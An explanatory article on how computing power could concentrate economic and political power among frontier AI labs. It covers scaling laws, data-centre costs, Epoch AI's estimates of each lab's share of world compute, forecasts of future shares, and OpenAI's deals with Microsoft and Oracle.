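# Compute as a source of power in frontier AI

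## How computing power could become power over others

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the chips that supply it. Frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need so much of it that their plans involve gigawatts of electricity and tens of billions of dollars. Some economists and critics of the industry argue that this need concentrates power in a few companies. Others answer that chip suppliers hold the power, or that it won't last because cheaper methods will emerge or investors will lose patience. Judging these arguments requires some knowledge of what labs can do with more compute and how much it costs.

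### Training, inference and how to count them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, the developer repeatedly feeds examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or do some work. Training and inference consist almost entirely of additions and multiplications, which are counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

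OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) set out two ways of estimating the computation used in a training run. If the developer has described the model fully, one multiplies the number of operations needed to pass a single example through it by three, then by the number of examples and the number of times the run goes through them. The factor of three is used because working out the adjustments to the model takes about twice as many operations as the pass itself. Otherwise, one multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the fraction of that speed they achieve, which OpenAI usually assumed to be a third. The two methods came within about 7 per cent of each other for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that made deep learning popular.

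Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as much computing per example as training does. But a developer trains a model once and runs it for every user request. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that inference already accounted for most neural-network computing.

Accelerators, the chips built for these calculations, differ in speed, so analysts measure a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined rated speed. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 35 days if they ran at one-third of their rated speed.

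Builders of data centres measure capacity in gigawatts because electricity often limits a site. Quartz (2026) likens one gigawatt to the output of a large nuclear plant. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, distinguishes the power drawn by the chips from that drawn by whole servers, by all the computing equipment, and by the entire facility, including cooling and lighting. Capacity usually means what the computing equipment can draw. An H100 with its share of server and network equipment needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power some 700,000 of them, enough to finish the 10^26 run in five days. The run that produces a finished model can therefore be a small part of what a lab does with a gigawatt in a year, with the rest going to trial runs, other research and inference.

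### What a scaling law says

Since about 2020 researchers have published scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the compute that went into training it. A common form is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the error (for a language model, how badly it predicts the next piece of text), C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Because b is small, returns diminish. With b at 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 per cent of the error above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of what is left, at ten times the price.

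The scaling laws mattered commercially because they were regular. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper published in *Economic Policy* the following year, point out that the laws reduce companies' uncertainty about how much to invest. According to figures they cite, each year over a 15-year period, developers of frontier models increased training compute about 4.1-fold and their spending on it about threefold.

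The scaling law has two limits that matter for any argument about power. It predicts a model's error, but doesn't directly predict how useful the model will be or what anyone will pay for it. It also holds only for a given set of methods. As those methods improve, which is called algorithmic progress, reaching the same error takes less compute.

### Where the argument came from

OpenAI's 2018 post reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Had it doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for chips, it would have grown sevenfold. The post was mostly about preparing for more capable systems. The largest runs at the time used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, a purchase a good university could just about consider. The post discussed who could take part only in an addendum, which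 noted that some AI research was becoming expensive and that policymakers should therefore consider increasing funding for academics.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later replied that such growth could not last, partly because training is expensive and AI chips are in limited supply. These constraints are reasons to expect both a slowdown and fewer competitors for whoever has the money and the chips.

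*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) was the first study to test that worry on a large body of data. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which AlexNet showed what graphics chips could do, as an unexpected shock. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how much each group would have published at AI conferences without the shock. Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed called the cause a "compute divide".

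The shift is well documented, but its cause is less certain. The big firms were also hiring professors away and held data that universities lacked, and the evidence for compute in particular comes from analysing the words in the papers. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers and found few differences between those in academia and industry, though people who already used a lot of compute wanted more. Respondents also reported shortages of talent and data, and Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidising compute alone could worsen inequalities.

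### The argument in five steps

Ahmed and Wahed were concerned with who gets to do research. The broader argument, that compute leads to power over people outside the field, needs five steps.

1. More compute gives better models. The scaling laws are the main support.
2. The sums needed exceed what almost anyone can raise.
3. Chips and electricity expand slowly, so early buyers shut out later ones.
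4. Better models earn more per unit of compute, and the earnings buy more compute.
5. Control of the best models, and of access to them, is power over others.

On the second step, *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports how much the industry is spending on AI data centres. A handful of companies account for most of this spending.

The rental market offers some evidence on the third. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. On-demand capacity had sold out, and customers who had capacity would not give it up. The largest buyers avoid that market. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* describes Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon ordering Nvidia's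 chips years ahead. Still, a shortage shuts people out only while it lasts. If suppliers catch up in two years, an early buyer's lead lasts only two years unless the buyer turns it into something more durable.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a loop in which compute makes better models, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Korinek and Vipra describe a second loop that doesn't depend on customers. A lab with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model sooner. The leader pulls further ahead if progress doesn't get harder too fast.

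### Fixed costs and the pull towards monopoly

Korinek and Vipra explain the economics behind steps 2 and 4. They divide the cost of a model into a large fixed cost for the main training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each area of use, and a low variable cost for running it. The average cost per unit sold is F/q + c, where F is the fixed cost, q the quantity sold and c the variable cost per unit. This average falls as q grows, which economists call economies of scale.

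Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a price of about $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed was close to its running cost. Suppose, for illustration, that two labs each faced both costs. A lab that sold 13 trillion tokens would have to recover $10 of training cost on every million, bringing its total cost to $20 per million. A lab that sold 130 trillion would have to recover only $1, for a total of $11, and the smaller lab couldn't match its price without losing money. As F rises, a market of a given size supports fewer firms. Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They add that the market is growing too, and that nobody knows whether the market or F will grow faster.

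The same paper contains the best evidence against a quick monopoly. In late 2023 OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. A year later 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that outsiders can still enter the market if they are willing to spend enough, though the need for such spending somewhat supports step 2.

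Fierce competition can come before concentration. When prices fall to the variable cost, nobody recovers F, and the market can stay that way only while investors cover the losses. Digital platforms went through a similar phase before all but one or a few competitors dropped out. In the meantime, low prices weaken step 4, because a better model that earns no margin doesn't pay for the next data centre.

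The variable cost of a useful result is no longer small, because an AI agent that plans, uses other software and checks its own work runs the model many times for a single task. This weakens the textbook case for natural monopoly. It also makes the computing capacity a lab controls more important, since a lab without spare chips has to turn customers away.

### Three meanings of power

"Power" in the fifth step can mean market power, the ability to keep prices above cost or keep competitors out. A high market share is weak evidence of market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reviews the research and stresses that efficient firms also win large shares, so economists have to judge each market separately.

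A company can also have the power to grant or refuse access, whatever it charges. Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley a head start over their competitors by letting them use GPT-4 before others could. Marciniak calls the general case "private governance", in which a firm's contracts and technical choices set conditions that other people must accept and cannot easily negotiate. He thinks the danger is greatest where the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. This test is useful because it depends mostly on the customer's alternatives and very little on the firm's size.

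AI companies could also gain political influence. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, argue that campaigns against data centres miss a larger problem, that AI companies intend to capture the value whole industries now create and use the money in politics. Groups with links to OpenAI and to Anthropic spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a Democratic congressional primary in New York. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township of 3,000 people settled, and construction is going ahead. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) also reports that technology leaders have put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise unlimited sums.

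Schneier and Sanders's argument depends on wealth, though, and any very rich industry could use its wealth the same way. Compute only explains why the wealth gathers where it does. They doubt that demand for large data centres will last, and their political conclusion doesn't require it to.

### Three rival views

Those doubts are part of the view that efficiency and open models will erode the labs' advantage. Schneier and Sanders point to Chinese labs such as Z.ai, whose near-frontier models are smaller and cheaper to run, to enthusiasts who run open-weight (downloadable) models on their own machines, and to Apple's and Google's support for AI on phones. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, agrees that such developments and rented cloud capacity lower some barriers to entry, but doubts that they remove the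 dependence on advanced chips, large clouds and finance.

How much a lead in compute is worth depends on what people will pay for. When every lab learns a better method, a lab with ten times the compute of a rival keeps that tenfold lead. By the scaling law, however, the gap in error between the two shrinks as both improve. The leader's advantage therefore fades if most customers want a model that is good enough, but a small gap can still be worth a great deal if they want the best one for research or for competing against each other.

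Another objection is that suppliers hold the power. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and one academic told Axios that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had "almost a monopoly". Another noted that any AI lab may lose out to a competitor, while the chip makers gain whichever lab wins. On this view, the labs are large customers in a weak position, and steps 1 to 3 are true but enrich the suppliers instead of the labs.

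Finally, investors may stop paying. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow. According to SemiAnalysis, data-centre space limited expansion in 2025 and chips limited it in early 2026, but by mid-2026 financing had become one of the main obstacles. Nvidia responded by guaranteeing minimum revenue to neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, in return for a share of what they earn above it.

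The usual precedent is the telecommunications boom. Marciniak recounts that capital expenditure by publicly listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because fibre-optic cable lasts while accelerators lose value quickly, and because profitable companies are paying for much of today's construction, whereas indebted newcomers paid for much of the fibre. A crash would end the growth in spending but not necessarily the concentration of computing power, since the firms with the most cash would survive and could buy what the others had built.

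### What a gigawatt costs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that building a gigawatt of capacity costs as much as $50 billion, a figure The Information repeated in a sponsored article. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026) reports that he has since raised this to $50 to 60 billion, and soon $80 to 100 billion. Huang's company sells the most expensive part, but Epoch AI's independent estimate is close to his lower figures. It puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, land and labour.

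A lab can rent instead. The H100 prices of $1.70 to $2.35 an hour come to about $15,000 to $21,000 per chip per year. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, that is roughly $10 to 15 million per megawatt per year, or $10 to 15 billion for the gigawatt. A second estimate is similar. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that SpaceX has rented out capacity on short notice at around $50 billion per gigawatt per year, three to four times what its peers charge, which implies about $12 to 17 million per megawatt per year for an ordinary deal. Renting spares the lab from raising $50 billion at the start, but a five-year contract in the middle of the $10 to 15 billion range still commits it to more than $60 billion.

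Epoch AI estimates that owning a typical gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. If the chips stay useful for only three years, the cost rises to about $13 billion a year, which would eliminate most or all of the owner's margin at ordinary rents.

Electricity makes up about 7 per cent of that bill, or about $590 million a year for the gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's figures for use and cooling and its assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which summarises an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, also finds that running costs are small compared with the capital outlay, and that power is the largest of them.

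These shares indicate how much a supplier's price matters, because a rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost (the cost-share rule).

percentage rise in product cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost of the gigawatt data centre by 7 per cent. Computing hardware makes up 68 per cent of the building cost in Epoch AI's estimate, so a rise of only 10 per cent in its price adds nearly 7 per cent, or $3 billion. Bernstein estimates that the foundry, which manufactures the chips, receives roughly 3 to 4 per cent of the building cost, and more where the data centre uses custom-designed AI chips. A foundry with a 3 to 4 per cent share could double its prices and add only that much to the building cost, so a supplier without competitors has a good deal of room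 to charge more.

The rule assumes that the buyer can get the input at some price and keeps using the same amount of it. It doesn't apply when the buyer can't get the input at all. If a finished one-gigawatt data center has no electricity, its owner saves the $590 million a year that electricity would have cost but still pays the other $7.9 billion, or about $22 million for each idle day.

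## Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply in total at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 15 to 20 per cent. These estimates suggest that a few labs had not yet cornered the supply, though Epoch also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than everyone else.

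In September 2026 Epoch AI turned this work into a public data explorer. The figures below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI gives each interval a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number. SpaceXAI is the AI division of SpaceX, formerly called xAI.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | What the estimate starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
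| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
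| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about two data-centre sites |

"Used" means available to the lab for research, training or inference. Some of the chips will have stood idle at times.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its total capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

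The calculation starts from OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts, which is rounded and so could be off by 50 megawatts either way. The figure most likely refers to the power of the computing equipment, but Epoch AI allows a 10 per cent chance that it covers whole facilities, in which case less of the power reaches the chips. Epoch AI also allows for errors in OpenAI's own count, and its middle estimate is 1,950 megawatts.

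The next step is to divide that power among chip types. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so the chips it adds in a given year should resemble the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Each type's share is based on the total power its chips need, because newer chips draw more power. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each, and OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, 60 megawatts would go to H100s and 40 to A100s.

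Dividing each block of power by the watts per chip gives the number of chips. A megawatt runs nearly 700 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, uses about 2,090 watts but is rated at 2.53 times the speed of an H100, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,200 H100e. A lab that expanded late therefore has more computing power per megawatt than one that expanded early.

Finally, Epoch AI repeats the whole calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their likely ranges. The middle result is 1.74 million H100e, and 90 per cent of results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

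OpenAI's cloud computing spending, reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a check on this estimate. Dividing its estimated spending rate at the end of the year by the hourly price of chips gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 H100e and spending gives 506,000. Still, the match for 2025 is good evidence, because a mistake about the meaning of "1.9 gigawatts" wouldn't affect the spending figure.

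The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it relies on a competitor's figure. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, but outsiders cannot tell whether these factors explain the whole gap.

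All these figures also measure chips by their rated speed, which is a rough guide to how much useful work they do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### Tenants and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips in the table. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A lab that rents chips decides how to use them while the contract lasts, but the owner decides who gets them afterwards. When SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, about 280,000 H100e moved from one lab's total to a competitor's without changing owner.

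Some compute falls between the two categories. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI cannot switch those chips to research. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, and including them might raise it by as much as a quarter. Epoch AI does include the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them and counts all the sales as its own revenue. The table therefore makes Anthropic's total look somewhat closer to OpenAI's than it would if both were counted the same way.

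With Google and Meta the difficulty is that the parent company owns plenty of chips and the lab gets only some of them. Google has about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Perhaps 3.4 million of these were running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders and also serves Google's own Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research account for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half:

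0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying that share to the 3.4 million running chips gives DeepMind 1.58 million, though the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone takes 40 per cent of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because together they would leave 10 per cent for the consumer versions of Gemini and all of Google's other services.

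At Meta, the competing use is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. They support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them chips. The assumption that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the chips is based on analysts' estimates, including offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI itself calls its range "vibe-sy". Meta also made the lab a much higher priority during 2025, so an estimate that was right in the summer may have been wrong by December.

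### How much is less than half?

The world total is also uncertain, because chips take time to install after delivery. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

The five central estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the larger total and 51 per cent of the smaller one. Their combined share is therefore probably less than half, though this is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic together have 18 per cent of the larger total and 24 per cent of the smaller. Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, recommender systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

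By these numbers, ownership of AI compute was much more concentrated than its use at the end of 2025, so anyone worried about concentration had more reason to look at the cloud companies than at the labs.

### The arithmetic of a growing share

If a lab's compute multiplies by g each year and the world's by w, the lab's share after t years is

share after t years = starting share × (g/w)^t

Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling to 40 per cent in about two and a half years and passing 80 per cent within five. It would reach 100 per cent after five years and seven months, after which the labs could grow only as fast as the total. In practice they would slow down earlier, because other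 companies hold much of the remaining capacity on long contracts.

For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the world's supply would have to quadruple every year as well. Chips have become only about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and Epoch AI calculates that capital expenditure would have to more than double annually to make up the difference. Even doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of the world's present output. The world could afford that only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster. Otherwise, the labs' compute could still grow for years, because a constant level of spending keeps adding new chips to the old ones.

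The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. The explorer launched with estimates that end in December 2025, but newer figures exist for some inputs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also finds that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If their compute grew in line with their spending and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, Anthropic's share would double in a year and a half, while OpenAI's would take nearly four years. Spending is an imperfect proxy for compute because rents rose in 2026, so a dollar bought less.

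### Patel's forecast

Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He argued this in an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Patel founded and runs SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the industry. He gave most of his figures without showing how he reached them.

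Patel argues that the companies that earn the most from compute can outbid the rest for it. A megawatt of compute costs $10 to 15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from one. A company that earns little more than the rent has to drop out when the price rises, whereas Anthropic can keep bidding. Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30 per cent of the capacity the world adds in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. New chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation, so the companies that get the newest capacity have a larger share of the world's computing power than of its gigawatts.

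Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. If the two labs took 30 per cent of the new capacity in 2026 and 45 per cent in 2027, they would have 31.5 of the first 80 gigawatts. To hold half of the capacity added over all three years, they would need 62 per cent of what is added in 2028. If each year's chips did twice as much computing per watt as the previous year's, 54 per cent would give them half of the added computing power. The forecast therefore requires their share of new capacity to keep rising after 2027, though not to the 70 to 80 per cent that Patel and his interviewer also discussed.

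OpenAI's own plans look more modest. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast was that it would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and Anthropic matches it, the two labs would take only just over a quarter of the capacity that Patel expects the world to add that year. Either lab may have contracted for more since then.

An older forecast is close to Patel's. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) predicted that OpenAI's share of world compute would rise from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027, and Anthropic's from 4 to 11 per cent. He expected the leading lab's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year and the world's 2.25-fold. If the two labs' combined share grew at a constant rate over that period, it would have been about 14 per cent at the end of 2025, slightly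 below Epoch AI's later estimate. Another year at the same rate would bring it to 47 per cent at the end of 2028. Dean underestimated the growth in world supply, which tripled in 2025. He also assumed that xAI would keep all its compute.

Epoch AI's illustration, counted from the end of 2025, reaches 50 per cent in early 2029. The three calculations arrive at nearly the same date, but they all extend a few years of unusually fast growth and would all be wrong if that growth stopped.

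### Can the labs keep outbidding everyone?

The figure of $50 million per megawatt overstates what labs earn from their compute as a whole, because it covers only the capacity that serves customers, which Patel puts at about 40 per cent of the total. Averaged over all of a lab's compute, revenue is $20 million per megawatt. Anthropic's accounts suggest a similar ratio. Its annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026, while its planned compute spending for that quarter was $24 billion annualised, as Epoch AI reports, so it was earning a little under $2 for each dollar spent on compute.

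A lab in that position can pay $25 million or more for an extra megawatt and use it immediately to serve customers. It could not pay that much for every megawatt it uses, but for now it doesn't have to, because its old contracts keep their original prices until they expire. Revenue may also grow fast enough to cover the difference. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion, and Patel thinks the labs could earn $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027.

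The price of renting AI chips is already rising. A one-year contract for an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. The price kept falling, as expected for an ageing chip, until it began to rise after October 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that even record capital expenditure was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the price increase. If so, their bidding raises their own costs, and part of what they earn from better models goes to the owners of the chips.

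They also face competition at the top of the market. According to Epoch AI, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. That is about $11.50 per chip per hour, roughly three times the price of a recent Nvidia chip on a long contract in August 2025. Google has its own chips, its own lab and a very profitable advertising business, and it can outbid most companies for as long as it wants.

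Owners may also be unwilling to sell, and Patel himself doubts that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell as much compute as the boldest version of his forecast requires. A typical cloud company must sign a customer before it can borrow the money to build, so it accepts an ordinary rent. For this reason, Patel expects most compute to rent for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. Meta and SpaceX can build with their own money and decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out. SpaceX rented chips to a direct competitor, which shows that a company with its own lab may still sell compute, but it held out for $25 to 40 million per megawatt.

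The labs' ability to pay also depends on selling better models than everyone else. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, run it on rented chips and earn more than the rent. OpenAI and Anthropic earn several times as much per megawatt because their models are better, but only from models that customers are allowed to use. In August Patel complained that OpenAI was holding back a model called Astra, and Anthropic the successor to Mythos, its most capable model, because of safety concerns and regulation. OpenAI has since released Astra, but longer delays would let open models catch up with what the labs have on sale, and the labs' revenue per megawatt would level off or fall. A lab can still use a withheld model for its own research, but its investors then have to cover the higher rents until the research produces something it can sell.

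## OpenAI and the companies that build its data centres

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents virtually all of its computing capacity, which grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over 2024 and 2025. OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017. Its cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. In May 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told a court that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026).

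These sums would not have paid for the data centres. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt costs $44 billion to build, so OpenAI's cloud bill that year would have paid for little more than a third of a gigawatt. OpenAI could grow so quickly only because other companies paid for construction first and charged it rent afterwards.

### Microsoft, from sole supplier to one of several

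Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and had invested $13.75 billion in the company by October 2024. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes their agreement, under which OpenAI promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, so part of the investment came back as sales. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, then one of the largest in the world. In return, Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology and a share of its profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that his company could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

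Relying on Microsoft as its single supplier became a problem for OpenAI when it wanted capacity faster than Microsoft would provide it. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI go elsewhere if Microsoft turned the work down. Microsoft gave up that right in late 2025, in a deal that allowed OpenAI to become a for-profit business (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure.

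In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. Under the terms published by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from OpenAI's models. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap that *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes as unspecified. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), the change allowed OpenAI to make deals with Microsoft's rivals, such as Amazon.

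Over 15 months, Microsoft gave up most of its control over where OpenAI bought computing and sold its models. It kept its shareholding and its 20 per cent share of OpenAI's revenue, and gained a very large order from OpenAI. OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft by promising far more money to several suppliers.

### Stargate and the Oracle contract

In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle announced Stargate, a planned joint venture that would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. These figures were stated intentions rather than contractual commitments.

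OpenAI has since moved from owning sites through the joint venture to renting them, according to *OpenAI Is Going Public. But Here’s the Complicated Part*, a post on the blog of Vested Finance, an investment platform. Some sites still carry the Stargate name although other companies own the equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, for example, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Epoch AI projects that the site will hold 5.1 million H100e at the end of 2028, nearly three times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

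The Oracle contract is much firmer. OpenAI has committed to pay $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, or $300 billion in total, according to the trade publication Capacity. Oracle's backlog of signed but undelivered work reached $455 billion in 2025, mainly because of this contract, according to CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*. OpenAI therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the backlog.

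Oracle had to build data centres before it could collect payment for their use. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, its capital expenditure rose 162 per cent to $55.66 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was minus $23.7 billion, and it planned to raise another $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares.

In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract. Its statement, quoted in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026), said that the campus at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra model, was nearly complete, and that a second campus of about a gigawatt, at Shackelford, had all its permits and was due to receive its first racks of new Nvidia chips within weeks. Oracle posted the statement a minute after the stock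 market closed and said in advance that any media reports to the contrary were wrong, without identifying any. The statement is the only evidence that the contract is fully funded, and the funding includes credit from Oracle's own vendors. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year.

### Nvidia's $100 billion

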